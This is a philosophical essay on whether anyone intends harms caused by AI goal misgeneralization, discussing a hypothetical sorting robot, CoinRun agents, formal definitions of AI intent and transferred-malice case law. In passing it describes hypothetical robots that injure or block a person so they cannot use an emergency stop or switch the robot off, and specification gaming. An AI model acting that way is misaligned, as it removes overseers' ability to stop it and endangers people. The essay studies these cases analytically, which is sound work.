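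On the plan test, whether the success was deviant depends on how detailed the designers' plan was. If they expected the agent to see the coin and go to it, the success was deviant, because the sight of the coin played little or no part. But people who use reinforcement learning leave the method open on purpose, so their plan cannot conflict with whatever method the agent learns. Lumer's question, whether the person would have gone ahead in the same way if he had known about the complication, gives a clearer answer. Designers who wanted an agent that seeks coins would have moved the coin in some of the levels, so for them the success was deviant, while those who wanted only a high score on those levels would have changed nothing.

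By contrast, the agent that followed the expert bot succeeded largely as its designers had planned. They had put the expert there to encourage the agent to learn from others, and it visited the spheres correctly by following the expert. The plan test therefore does not count its success as deviant, yet its goal still misgeneralized. So a goal can misgeneralize without a deviant success in training.

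If deviance depends on how reliably the route leads to the result, the CoinRun agent's success was not deviant either. In the levels that Langosco and colleagues used for training, an agent that headed right and survived the obstacles was bound to reach the coin. But the success was deviant if one also considers levels where the coin is somewhere else. Designers overlook those levels when they treat the training levels as a fair sample of the game.

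The sensitivity test compares what the designers intended with what they might have intended instead. If they had wanted the agent to stop halfway through each level and had rewarded it for that, it would probably have learned to stop there. If they had wanted it to reach the right-hand wall, it would have behaved exactly as it did, but an agent that wanted the coin would also have behaved that way in the training levels. Within training, then, the agent's behavior did correspond to the designers' intentions, so its success there passes the test. The agent's behavior did not vary with the position of the coin, but the test concerns the link between the designers' intentions and what followed from them, not the link between the agent and the coin.

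On Frankfurt's account of guidance, the designers guided the agent only in part. Like his coasting driver, they could step in at any time, by stopping or changing the training. They would have done so if the agent had stopped collecting coins, so they guided it to the coins. But they did not guide it toward one goal over another, because the score would have been the same for either. Reaching the coin also ended the level in training, so nobody could see what the agent would have done next.

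The training success is deviant only under the plan test, and only on an assumption about what the plan contained. Whether or not the success was deviant, that doesn't make a later harm intentional. Even if the designers intentionally trained an agent to collect coins in the training levels, its behavior in new levels was a further effect that they neither wanted nor expected, like waking a dog by switching on a light.

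### The owner who wished for the harm

In a second version of the sorting robot case, the owner hates a business rival and often wishes he would get hurt. One evening the owner sets the robot to its ordinary work. The rival walks through the warehouse in a red jacket and the robot injures him, so this time the harm matches something a person wanted.

The harm does not match anything the owner intended. He started the robot to sort crates, as he would have on any other evening, and did nothing in order to hurt his rival. His hatred caused nothing, so even the bare causal theory, which wrongly counts the gunman as an intentional killer, is right about this case. We may be right to think less of the owner than of a friendlier man, but he acted no differently.

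A deviant chain requires the owner's wish to be one of the causes. Suppose he knows the rival will be on the floor that evening, vaguely believes that accidents happen around machinery, and starts the robot for that reason. He does not know that the robot goes by color. Now his wish and his belief cause him to act, and the result he wished for follows.

His plan contained no step in which the robot would mistake the rival for a crate. At most he hoped that something would happen, so on the plan test he did not injure the rival intentionally. The injury was not intentional on the sensitivity test either, because if he had wanted the foreman hurt instead, the robot would still have gone for the man in the red jacket. He also did not guide the robot, since he had no idea what it would do once it was running.

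The reliability test is less straightforward. Sorting robots seldom injure visitors, so the owner's success looks like a fluke and therefore deviant. But if the rival always wears red, starting the robot whenever he visits would usually injure him in the same way, and a test based only on the success rate has to count the injury as intentional. That seems wrong, because the owner had no idea why his method worked. Mele and Moser's definition handles the case better, because the owner had neither evidence that things would happen this way nor a reliable skill.

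All four verdicts concern his starting the robot. If he is standing next to the emergency stop, sees the robot turn toward his rival and deliberately leaves it running, he has made its unexpected behavior part of his plan, and from that moment he intends the harm.

### Whether designers intend whatever earns the score

The main objection to this view is that designers write an objective and let training find something that satisfies it, so perhaps they have accepted in advance whatever it finds.

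This objection draws mostly on Hilbert's (2026) *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*. He argues that people specify an objective for every machine learning system before it learns anything, in effect giving it a destination and letting it find the route. He quotes Anscombe's remark that it is nonsense to pretend not to intend the means one takes to a chosen end. He also holds that emergent behavior, including goal misgeneralization, is a downstream consequence of human intentions interacting with training environments.

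Even if designers intend whatever earns the score, the objection does not apply to the usual harm from misgeneralization. Injuring the person in the red jacket earned the robot nothing, and the agent that followed the wrong bot was losing points. The objection applies much better to specification gaming, because a robot that hides crates behind a shelf earns its score by doing so. If the designers really did not care how the crates disappeared, they would have little to complain about.

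A defender of the objection could reply that the designers accepted the whole policy because it scored well in training, and that its behavior in new conditions came with it. But Anscombe's remark is about means. Heading right was a means to the coins in training, but the injury in the warehouse was not a means to anything the designers wanted. An employer who hires a clerk because of a good test result does not intend the clerk's later thefts, even if hiring him made them possible.

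It is also doubtful that people have intentions as open as the objection requires. Keil discusses a woman who takes great care to ensure her own death, survives, and dies of pneumonia three days later. She might have said "so be it". A person with what Keil calls a "stoic" intention aims at a result and accepts any incident that helps to bring it about, but he concludes that there are presumably no such intentions. In the standard cases of deviance, the person did not foresee the interfering event, and perhaps could not have, so it could not have been part of the intention. Saying "so be it" afterwards only hides the fact that nobody intended what happened. An intention that included every accident would also blur the difference between what people do and what happens to them.

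The argument from foresight seems too strong, because people often accept in advance things they could not list. A customer who tells a locksmith to open a door and says he doesn't care how has an ordinary intention that covers methods he has never heard of. A reward function is a little like this instruction. But if the locksmith burned the house down, nobody would take the customer's words to cover that. He meant any of the usual methods, without unreasonable damage or expense. So one can allow, against Keil, that people have fairly open intentions and still deny that these extend to every outcome. The robot's designers would have changed its training if they had known about the red jacket, which is good evidence that their intention had limits too.

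Hilbert says that hardly anyone ever intends a harmful output, and he grades responsibility by how specific a person's intention was and how foreseeable the harm was. He compares designers to makers of dice. Someone who makes a one-sided die knows what it will show, while someone who makes a fair six-sided die has chosen the odds but not the result of any throw. The comparison fits the robot's designers fairly well, except that they did not know some of the possible outcomes.

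### Whether anyone is responsible

If nobody intended an injury, it can seem that nobody is responsible for it. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued for a conclusion close to this, but from premises about control and knowledge, not intention. On his account, a person is responsible for something only if she knows the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives based on them. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator by specifying in the manual what the machine will do. An operator who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

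This division fails for a learning machine. The operator cannot rely on the manual, because the machine changes its own behavior, and the manufacturer cannot predict what it will learn. Matthias imagines a robot pet that discovers it can save its battery by galloping, and then runs into a child and injures him. He thinks it would be unjust to blame either the parents or the manufacturer for something neither could control. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap.

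His argument is most convincing for machines that go on learning while people use them. *Goal Misgeneralization* gives a small example, an agent that earned reward by chopping down trees and had no separate training period. As it got better at chopping, it usually cut down every tree, and it learned to leave enough standing only after a long spell with almost no reward. When the researchers prevented trees from growing back once they were all gone, the agent still cut them all down. Some of the mistakes that Matthias calls unavoidable in this kind of learning therefore cannot be corrected afterwards.

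If the robot with the wrong goal stops learning before anyone puts it to work, its designers can test it first. They also have more control than the word "unpredictable" suggests. In another experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*, agents that had trained for 25 steps at a time kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, but agents that had trained for 100 steps at a time did not. Learning after training doesn't always make things worse, either. In *CoinRun*, one agent kept learning in the new levels without any reward there, and it went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent got stuck. Still, designers can test only for the differences they think of, and the robot's designers would have had to think of red clothing.

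Matthias allows in a footnote that the manufacturer of a learning elevator might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings, but he treats this as a separate point. It deserves more weight, because if a company knows that learned goals can go wrong in ways it cannot predict, that knowledge is highly relevant to its decision to sell, even if it could not have predicted this particular accident.

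In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (2021), Zoë Porter develops this idea for the hardest cases. She imagines a care home that uses robots to help its residents stand up. The robots adapt to each person and were developed with help from experts in elder care. One day a resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the robot wrenches his shoulders and wrists. Porter accepts that people may lack both control and knowledge at the moment of such a harm. She denies that this leaves a gap in responsibility, because people decided to delegate the task to the machine, and responsibility traces back to that decision. It falls on those who designed, approved and deployed the system.

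Her argument depends on distinguishing between attributing a harm to someone and blaming them for it. Attributing the harm to the care home manager means that his decision is open to moral judgment because of it. He is also blameworthy if he was negligent, if his assessment of the risk left out moral values, or if the purpose of using the robot did not justify the risk it imposed. On her view, the injury in the sorting robot case is attributable to both the designers and the deployer. Whether they are to blame depends partly on whether clearing spoiled food justified running a powerful machine among people who had not agreed to the risk.

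A skeptic could reply that attribution without control or knowledge is just causation. Porter can answer that attribution covers fewer people than causation does. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, count someone as causally responsible if their action was a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the event. This definition includes whoever chose red for the tags, and perhaps the person who bought the jacket, though neither of them delegated anything to the robot. The same paper separates causal responsibility from the duties of a role, liability to legal sanction, and moral responsibility.

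The absence of an intention therefore does not settle who is responsible in any of these senses. It does rule out blaming the designers for meaning to cause injury, but this leaves no gap in responsibility, because none of them meant to. Whether they foresaw the injury is a separate question. A deployer who had seen the robot reach for a red coat the week before and put it back to work would have much more to answer for, even without intending to hurt anyone.

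## The view that the system intended the harm

Only the robot picked out the person in the red jacket and moved toward them. Its designers were elsewhere, and the deployer had only switched it on. If a trained system can have intentions, the robot is the most natural candidate for having intended the harm.

Judging whether the system intended the harm requires a definition of intention that applies to machines without first settling whether they have minds. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines the intention with which an agent acts, meaning its reason for choosing that action. On this definition, an agent intends to cause a result by its action if some other action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause the result too. Suppose Alice waters her plants and they grow. She would have no reason to water them if they were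 certain to grow anyway, so she waters them with the intention of making them grow.

Side effects fail this test. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would leave the garage alone if the money were coming anyway, but he would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car. Necessary steps toward an end pass the test. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, run the espresso machine and keep anyone from switching it off first, because it could skip any of these steps that was certain to happen anyway.

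### The inequality

The formal version also covers people who act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look generous and to get a tax deduction, but she would not give for any one of these reasons alone. Ward and colleagues therefore let an agent intend a set of results together, but only the smallest set that makes the alternative just as good. This excludes the newsletter that the charity starts sending her. The formal version also allows for chance, so an agent can intend a result in some circumstances and not in others. A spy might send signals to lead submarines into a minefield. If a signal gets lost and a submarine wanders into the minefield at random, the spy did not intentionally cause that, because it would have happened whatever he did.

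An agent that follows a policy π intends a set of results **Y** if there is an alternative policy π̂ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{U\in\mathbf{U}}U\Big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\Big[\sum_{U\in\mathbf{U}}U_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi\mid W}}\Big]$$

and no smaller set of results or circumstances would do. **U** is the set of utilities, the quantities the agent cares about, and the sum adds them up. The symbol 𝔼 stands for the expected value, the average over everything uncertain, when the agent follows the policy in the subscript. π̂ comes from a reference set of policies that the agent could have followed instead. *W* lists the circumstances in which each result counts as intended. The subscript on the right means that, in those circumstances, the results in **Y** stay at the values they would have had under π, whatever the agent now does. The left side is thus what the agent expects from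 its actual policy, and the right side is what it would expect from the alternative if it got the results in **Y** for free.

### The sorting robot's calculation

Suppose the robot assigns a value of 1 to a red thing being compacted and −0.1 to moving it. When it meets the person in the red jacket, it can go after the red thing or stand still. Going after it is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and standing still is worth 0. To find out what the robot intends, one holds different results fixed and checks whether standing still would then be worth at least 0.9.

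| Result held fixed | Value of standing still | At least 0.9? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No |
| The red thing is compacted | 1 | Yes |
| The person is injured | 0 | No |
| Both | 1 | Yes, but the first result is enough alone |

We can hold the injury fixed by supposing that the person gets hurt anyway, perhaps by slipping on a wet floor, while nothing red goes into the compactor. The robot would still have its reason to go after the jacket, so it intends to compact the red thing, not to injure a person.

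In the warehouse, what the robot intended and the harm were one event under two descriptions, as lighting the room and waking the dog were. But the woman at the switch knows what a dog is, whereas the robot's model of the world contains no injury that one could hold fixed. So even if we grant that the robot had intentions, it intended something that was in fact a harm without intending it as a harm.

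This result may seem too lenient, since only the robot's ignorance keeps it from counting as intending the harm. *Definitions of Intent for AI Derived From Common Law* (Ashton 2020) adapts two legal categories of intent to machines. A system directly intends a result if it desires the result and chooses an action that can foreseeably cause it. Ashton infers desire from the system's value function, its estimate of how much reward it can expect from each situation. A system obliquely intends a result that it does not desire but knows is almost certain to accompany something it directly intends. For example, a delivery drone that takes a diagonal shortcut past a skyscraper obliquely intends to fly close to the skyscraper, even though its value function gives no weight to the building. The sorting robot does not obliquely intend the harm either, because it does not know that the red thing is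 a person.

Ashton points out that many systems trained by reinforcement learning have no model of the world and foresee nothing. Courts must therefore either judge a machine's intent by an objective standard or accept that some designs never intend to break any law, which might also protect their owners.

Another of Ashton's examples shows that whether a result counts as intended can depend heavily on who describes it. A drone crosses a city divided into nine squares, with a no-fly zone in the middle. From the starting corner, its value function assigns −1.4 to the middle square and −2.4 to the two squares beside it, so the drone flies through the middle. Ashton concludes that it directly intended to enter the prohibited area, although nothing in its value function marks the square as prohibited. By the same reasoning, the robot would directly intend the injury if a court treated "red thing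 compacted" and "person injured" as one state of the world. Ward and colleagues instead describe results as the agent's own model represents them. This is closer to the ordinary idea of intention, in which what a person meant to do depends on how he saw what he was doing.

A learned goal can also include the harm itself. For example, designers might reward a security robot for disabling intruders in simulation, and the robot might learn to disable anyone who moves at night. If it then injures a cleaner, the injury is its aim, and it would have no reason to act if the cleaner were already disabled. Offering a robot a choice could show which kind of goal it has. If a sorting robot is indifferent between a red crate and a person in red, it has no particular goal concerning people, but if it passes several red crates to reach the person, it probably does.

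Harm can also be a means to the system's goal. Suppose someone is about to press the emergency stop before the sorting robot gets a red crate to the compactor, and the robot has learned that injured people do not press it. Knocking the person down first takes another 0.1 off the plan's value, leaving 0.8. If the person were certain to be injured anyway, the robot could go straight to the crate, for 0.9. It therefore intends the injury, though it places no value on injuries. One could object, as with Bennett's bomber, that the robot needs the person only to be out of reach of the button. Whether it intends the injury or only the person's absence then depends on which of them, in its model, keeps the button from being pressed.

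### Watching whether a system changes course

The calculation assumed that the robot's utilities were known, but a trained network's utilities usually are not. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioral version. Observers hold a result fixed in the actual environment and check whether the system acts differently. The system intends the result if its behavior changes and no smaller set of results would have caused the change. They prove that the two versions agree for a system that chooses the best policy however the environment changes and drops a plan as soon as the plan gains it nothing.

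They tried this on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They instructed it to make a user say "banana", and it hinted at a yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user had already mentioned a banana, but kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple. On this evidence, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" and not "apple".

They also concluded that a CoinRun agent trained in the usual way had not intended to get the coin, because it still headed for the end of the level when experimenters put the coin directly in front of it. They concluded that a second agent, trained with the coin in varied places, had intended to get the coin, because it no longer traveled to the end in the same test.

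The first verdict is probably right, but that observation alone does not establish it. CoinRun has no penalty for moving, so an agent that wanted the coin and already had it would lose nothing by carrying on to the right. The proof excludes this case by assuming that agents drop plans that no longer benefit them, but a trained network may not. In the calculation for the sorting robot, the penalty of 0.1 excludes it, because a robot that would get the result anyway would do better by standing still. The better evidence about CoinRun is that the agents of Langosco and colleagues generally ignored coins that they would have had to change route to reach.

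It is harder to say what the first agent did intend. Ward and colleagues describe its goal as reaching the end of the level. But the agent kept moving right even after passing through a permeable end wall, so reaching the end did not make it change course either. Subject to the same caution about free movement, this agent may not have intended any result. Ashton's method would probably give a different answer, because the agent's critic rated the end of the level highly, though the critic did not choose the moves. The sorting robot is a better candidate for intention, because it would turn to something else if another machine took the red thing to the compactor first.

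### Whether a system's own chain can be deviant

Ward and colleagues apply their definition to Chisholm's nervous driver, whom they call Louis. They treat intention as relative to the agent's own causal model. In Louis's model, his uncle and the pedestrian are two different people, so running over the pedestrian does not help kill his uncle. By their definition, he therefore did not intentionally cause the pedestrian's death or his uncle's, even though the pedestrian was in fact his uncle.

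This works because Louis did not know whom he was hitting. The case of the gunman and the wild pigs is harder. He would not have fired if his enemy had been certain to die anyway, so he had the intention to kill him, and the enemy died. Ward and colleagues distinguish the intention with which someone acts from intentional action, and deviance is a problem about intentional action. Their rule about circumstances might help, because the gunman's model included circumstances in which the bullet hit but none in which pigs killed his enemy. His intention could then be said not to cover the circumstances in which the death occurred. But on a strict reading, this would also exclude the soccer player, whose model may not have included the goalkeeper's slight deflection. The rule therefore still leaves the question of how closely events must match the plan.

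A machine's causal chain can go wrong in the same ways as a person's. Suppose the sorting robot drives toward a red crate and bumps a shelf, and the crate falls onto a conveyor that feeds the compactor. Like the gunman, the robot gets the result it was pursuing, but by a different route from the one it was following. A case like the climber's is harder to construct, since the goal itself would have to disrupt the robot's control of its body. Perhaps evaluating a very attractive target draws so much current that the motor controller fails, and the arm drops the crate into the compactor.

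In the accident with the red jacket, unlike in either of these cases, the robot detected red, moved toward it and handled it by the same process that had worked in training. It would have gone elsewhere if it had learned to compact blue things, so its behavior was sensitive to its goal. If it intended to compact the red thing, there was therefore nothing deviant about how it did so.

The case is not one of mistaken identity either. The man who shot his uncle took him for a watchman, but the robot did not take the person for a crate. It was looking for something red and found it. The error was in the goal, and the causal chain from a bad goal to its fulfillment need not be deviant.

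### Measuring how hard a system tried

Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, measures intention by degree and without any utilities. His question is how likely a system's policy makes a harm, compared with what the system could have done. Let *P*<sub>max</sub> be the probability of the harm if the system did its utmost to bring it about, *P*<sub>min</sub> the probability if it did its utmost to avoid it, and *P*<sub>π</sub> the probability under its actual policy. Then

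$$\sigma=P_{\max}-P_{\min}\qquad\qquad \rho=\frac{P_{\pi}-P_{\min}}{P_{\max}-P_{\min}}$$

He calls σ the system's agency, meaning how much its choices could affect the outcome, and ρ its intention quotient. A quotient near 1 is evidence that the system was trying to cause the harm. If σ is small, the evidence is weak whatever the quotient, because the system could have made little difference.

He tested this on a simulated car that hits a pedestrian at a crosswalk, where a parked truck blocks the view and a puddle makes the road slippery. He required an agency of at least 0.5 for any verdict. A quotient of at least 0.75 then counted as intention, and one of at most 0.25 as its absence. The car's quotient in the accident was 0.73, but its agency was only 0.18, so the method gave no verdict. It then generated variations of the accident, with the truck removed, the road drier or the pedestrian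 less cautious. After 20 variations, the quotient averaged 0.84 and agency 0.50, enough for a finding of intention. The finding was correct, since he had programmed the car to hit the pedestrian if it got the chance. A car designed to drive recklessly had a quotient near 0.53 and got no verdict even after 100 variations, while a cautious car had a quotient of 0.14. He had built all three cars by hand, so the experiment only illustrates the method.

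Comparing probabilities does not distinguish an end from a side effect. Bob's fire makes the loss of Alice's car about as likely as he could make it, so his quotient for destroying the car would be close to 1. The comparison also makes the verdict on the sorting robot depend on whether, and how often, an investigator varies the color of the person's jacket. The robot's quotient is near 1 when the person wears red, because it then injures them almost as reliably as it could, and near 0 when they wear blue. If half the jackets were red, and the robot's choices mattered equally in each case, the average would be about 0.5 and there would be no verdict. If only a quarter were red, the average would be 0.25, which counts as evidence that the robot did not intend the injury.

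Cano Córdoba acknowledges that he does not model beliefs. His method would count a car that misreads speed limits of 30 as 80, and therefore speeds only in slow zones, as speeding intentionally, even though the car is trying to obey the signs. He answers that for other people on the road, such a systematic flaw is equivalent to intentional speeding. That may be a good reason to hold the manufacturer to a high standard, but it concerns how dangerous the car is, not what it was trying to do. His method can therefore attribute intent to a system that was ignorant of what it was doing. Under the definition of Ward and colleagues, a system does not intend harms that its model leaves out.

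### Intentions in too many places

Ward and colleagues report an awkward result from their own behavioral test for intent. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Its behavior changed when the outcome was already guaranteed, so a naive application of the test implies that it had intended the user to learn how to make the explosive.

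They suggest two explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it, just as Louis did not connect the pedestrian with his uncle. Or it may have understood all along, and the mention of C-4 shifted the balance between its training to be helpful and its training to be harmless. In that case it may have intended to instruct the user. Either way, the experiment changed more than the result it was meant to fix, because guaranteeing something to a language model in conversation means adding words, which may have their own effects. A useful control would have the user name C-4 without claiming to know how to make it. If GPT-4 also refused then, neither refusal would be evidence of what it had intended.

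On this test, even very simple devices may have intentions. A thermostat turns off the heating when sunshine warms the room, so its behavior changes once something else has produced the result. Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioral definition may ascribe intent to any system that adapts, and say that the definition is more appropriate the better one can model the system as a rational agent. This reply is reasonable if intention comes in degrees, but it is less satisfying for anyone who needs a yes or no, as a court usually does, because they must still decide how rational a system has to be.

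Running the full test is impractical because an observer has to check every combination of results to show that no smaller set would do, and 20 candidate results have more than a million combinations. Ward and colleagues skipped this step for CoinRun, and concluded only that getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for heading to the end. Observers also need to share the system's causal model and decide when a language model's reply has changed enough to matter. The test is more useful when there is one suspected aim. For example, Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a model to cheat. Researchers could tell it that a perfect score was already assured, and see whether it still took harmful steps.

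### Beliefs and desires

A skeptic can accept all of this and deny that it has anything to do with intention, because an intention requires beliefs and desires, and a program that behaves as if it had them may have neither. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) observes that people say a phone "thinks" they are in the car park, and that this is harmless because nobody takes it seriously. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of explaining things the intentional stance. People more easily forget that it is a stance when they talk to chatbots. According to *LLMorphism* (2026), Shanahan later warned that conversation with a language model can create the illusion of being with a thinking creature, although such systems lack the connection to the world that people have. He does not rule out that some system built on a language model could deserve to be described as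 having beliefs and intentions.

Ward and colleagues define "intends" by a behavioral test, partly to give the word a precise meaning that doesn't assume a humanlike mind. But our practices of blame and punishment developed around the older meaning, and they don't automatically apply under a new definition. Someone who learns that the robot intended, in this technical sense, to compact a red thing knows how the robot would behave if the thing were already compacted, but not yet whether it makes sense to resent the robot.

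List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, thinks the case for machine beliefs and desires is stronger than this suggests. He defines beliefs as representations of how things are and desires as representations of a target state, or rankings of such states. When the best explanation of a system's behavior treats it as an agent, he takes that as evidence that it is one, just as the success of explanations involving gravity is evidence for gravity. A system can be both an algorithm and an agent. Human beings are collections of cells, and we still explain how they vote by their beliefs and desires rather than by their neurons.

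List adds a condition about control. A goal causes an action if the system would not have acted that way without the goal, and would have acted the same way in similar circumstances with it. The sorting robot seems to meet this condition, since it would have ignored the person if it had learned to find spoilage instead, and it goes for red things in every aisle. This doesn't settle whether anything inside the robot represents a target state, because its behavior is only partial evidence of that.

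For language models, philosophers and researchers disagree more sharply. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) examines language agents, which are programs that use a language model and keep their beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. It concludes that many theories of belief and desire imply that such agents have both. Psychofunctionalism, which defines mental states by the roles that science finds for them in human minds, may be an exception, because these programs are built so differently from human minds. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the kinds of agency people attribute to them. It discusses an argument that a model's words refer to things in the world, and objects that a model could produce words that refer without doing so intentionally. Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean being about something, and a map is about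 a city without intending anything.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that it is hard in practice to infer a language model's beliefs from its behavior, because its goals are also uncertain and many combinations of goals and beliefs would explain the same behavior. By contrast, an observer who sees a dog near unattended food can guess what it wants, and so infer what it believes from what it does. In a pure conversation, a model's words are also its only actions, so the paper suggests studying systems such as coding agents, whose actions may contradict their words. The sorting robot is easier to interpret because it never talks and its designers can test its one apparent goal by changing colors.

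Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, accepts that some AI systems have agency in a minimal sense, meaning that they are distinct from their environment and act by themselves in accordance with a goal or norm. But she argues that the goal belongs to the people who designed, researched and approved the system. A machine may set itself sub-goals, but these serve the larger goal its makers gave it. Only more advanced agents, such as adult humans, pursue goals of their own. She discusses Matthias's example of a robot pet that injures a child, and says that the pet may have been serving its purpose of entertaining but broke a safety norm that its designers should have built in. On her view, an AI system cannot be morally responsible.

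Misgeneralized goals are a difficult case for this argument. "Compact red things" was never a goal of the designers, and in the warehouse it did not serve any goal they had. Popa could reply that it is only a defect in the pursuit of a human goal, like a clock running fast, and not a goal itself. But we would expect a robot pursuing the designers' goal to ignore the person in the red jacket, and one pursuing the learned goal to do what this robot did. If a goal is borrowed because somebody else set it, this one is less borrowed than most, since nobody set it. Popa could still be right about responsibility. A robot might have a goal of its own but be unable to understand a reason for giving it up, and blaming it for the injury would then be pointless.

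## The view that a human's intention transfers to the harm

Blaming the robot may be pointless, but some person may have acted with a wrongful intention and harmed someone other than the intended victim. Courts have dealt for centuries with people who aimed at one person and hurt another. The rule they apply is called transferred intent in American law and transferred malice in English law. Lord Mustill stated it in the House of Lords' *Attorney General's Reference No 3 of 1994* (1997). If someone acts intending to cause a particular kind of harm to one person, and unintentionally does that kind of harm to another, the court may add his intention to the harm he did when it decides whether he committed a crime against the person he hurt.

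The rule could matter for misgeneralized goals because it can connect a person's intention to a victim he never thought of. The judges who developed it were deciding cases about apples, stones and belts, so one has to work out from their decisions what it would require for a trained system.

### The apple, the stone and the belt

The oldest case that lawyers usually cite dates from the 1570s. John Saunders wanted to kill his wife so that he could marry another woman. Alexander Archer advised him to use poison and bought it for him, and Saunders gave it to his wife in a roasted apple. She ate a little and handed the rest to their three-year-old daughter, Eleanor. Saunders told his wife that apples were bad for small children, but he let Eleanor eat it because he feared that taking it away would make people suspect him. His wife recovered and Eleanor died. The judges held that Saunders had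 murdered his daughter. They did not think his wife was guilty, because she did not know about the poison.

The judges reasoned that Saunders was the original cause of the death, and that it would go unpunished if they did not punish him. This had little to do with moving an intention from one person to another. Crofts's *The Poisoned Apple of Malice* argues that modern lawyers misread the case when they reduce malice to a state of mind. Legal writers of the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries used "malice" to mean wickedness in a broad sense, so that no wicked killer would escape, and they regarded poisoning as wicked in itself. The case is also an odd example of an accident, since Saunders watched Eleanor eat the apple and could have stopped her.

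In *R v Pembliton* (1874), the defendant threw a stone at people during a fight, but it missed them and broke a window. The prosecution charged him with maliciously damaging the window, and the jury found that he had not intended to break it. The prosecutor argued that throwing the stone without just cause was enough. Justice Blackburn answered that the defendant's malice was only of a particular kind, and the court quashed the conviction. Blackburn added that the jury could have convicted if they had found that the defendant knew the glass would probably break and was reckless about it.

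The result was different in *R v Latimer* (1886). Latimer quarreled with a man in a pub and swung his belt at him. The belt glanced off and severely wounded a woman. The court upheld Latimer's conviction for maliciously wounding her. Lord Justice Bowen explained that Pembliton's offense had required malice toward property, while Latimer's required malice toward a person. Latimer had that malice, although it was toward the man he swung at and not the woman he injured.

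More than a century later, the House of Lords had to decide how far this reasoning extends. A man had stabbed a woman who was pregnant with his child. She recovered, but 17 days later she gave birth very prematurely, and the baby died after 121 days from the effects of the early birth. Prosecutors charged the father with murdering the baby, although he had meant to hurt only the mother. Lord Mustill thought this stretched the doctrine too far, because the intention would have to transfer twice, from the mother to the fetus and then from the fetus to the child it would become. On his account, a court that applies the doctrine treats the intended victim and the actual victim as if they were one person, which makes sense only if the original intention and the actual event are to some degree compatible. He found no such compatibility here, so the father was not guilty of murder. He could still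 be guilty of manslaughter, as *The Independent* reported in *Premature baby's death not murder but manslaughter* (1997).

The UK Supreme Court's *R v Gnango* (2011) went the other way. In 2007 Armel Gnango, aged 17, took a gun to a car park in south London, looking for a man who he said owed him money. A man with a red bandana over his face began shooting at him, and Gnango fired back. A bullet from the other man's gun killed Magda Pniewska, a care worker on her way home. Both sides accepted that the man in the bandana had murdered her, because he had been trying to kill or seriously injure Gnango and his malice transferred to her. They disputed whether Gnango had murdered her too.

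The prosecution argued that by joining in a shoot-out, Gnango had encouraged the other man to shoot at him. Transferred malice applies to people who help or encourage a crime as well as to those who carry it out. So if Gnango had encouraged the other man's attempt to kill him, and that attempt killed Pniewska instead, he was guilty of her murder. The court held that both gunmen were guilty, with Lord Kerr dissenting (London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association, *Intended victim guilty of murder*, 2011). The decision stretches the doctrine a long way, because Gnango's guilt depended partly on another man's intention to kill him. But the doctrine still requires someone to have intended to kill or seriously injure a person.

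### What the rule requires

In all of these cases, the doctrine requires a wrongful intention. The victim may differ from the intended one, but the harm must be of the kind the defendant intended, which is why Latimer was guilty and Pembliton was not.

"Kind of harm" is a broad category. In English law, a person who intends serious injury and causes death is guilty of murder, even if he never considered that the victim might die. Combined with transferred malice, this rule makes a man guilty of murder if he tries to break his enemy's legs and accidentally kills a bystander. Lord Mustill considered the serious-injury rule an anomaly that no longer had any principle to support it, but he accepted that it was the law.

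Some cases that look like transferred intent are not. The man who shot his uncle, mistaking him for a watchman, intended to kill the person in front of him, so the court does not need to transfer his intention. Lord Mustill made a similar point about a terrorist who hides a bomb on an aircraft. The terrorist may not know who will be on board, but his intention covers everyone who might be. The same is true of someone who fires into a crowd.

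American tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, has traditionally been looser than criminal law. An intention to commit one of five old wrongs (battery, assault, false imprisonment, trespass to land and trespass to goods) can count as the intention for any of the others. A man in Pembliton's position could therefore owe damages for the window as an intentional wrong, because he meant to hit somebody. Criminal courts require a closer match, partly because a conviction punishes the defendant.

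### The right victim by the wrong route

Latimer injured an unintended victim in much the way he had planned to injure his target, whereas the gunman with the wild pigs killed his target in a way he had not planned. Most of the English cases concern only the first problem, harm to an unintended victim. Section 2.03 of the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 for states to adopt, deals with both.

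Delaware has a version of this section, which PocketLaw's *Intentional or knowing causation; different result from that expected* reproduces. A result outside the defendant's intention normally does not count as intentionally caused, with two exceptions. The first covers a result that differs from what he intended only because it affects a different person or different property, or because it is less serious. Latimer falls under this exception. The second covers harm of the kind that his conduct would probably have caused, unless it came about in a way "too remote or accidental" to affect his guilt or the seriousness of his offense. The gunman's case falls under this one. The Cowlitz Tribe's *Article II. Liability Principles* has a similar provision, which explicitly states that the harm may have "occurred in a different way."

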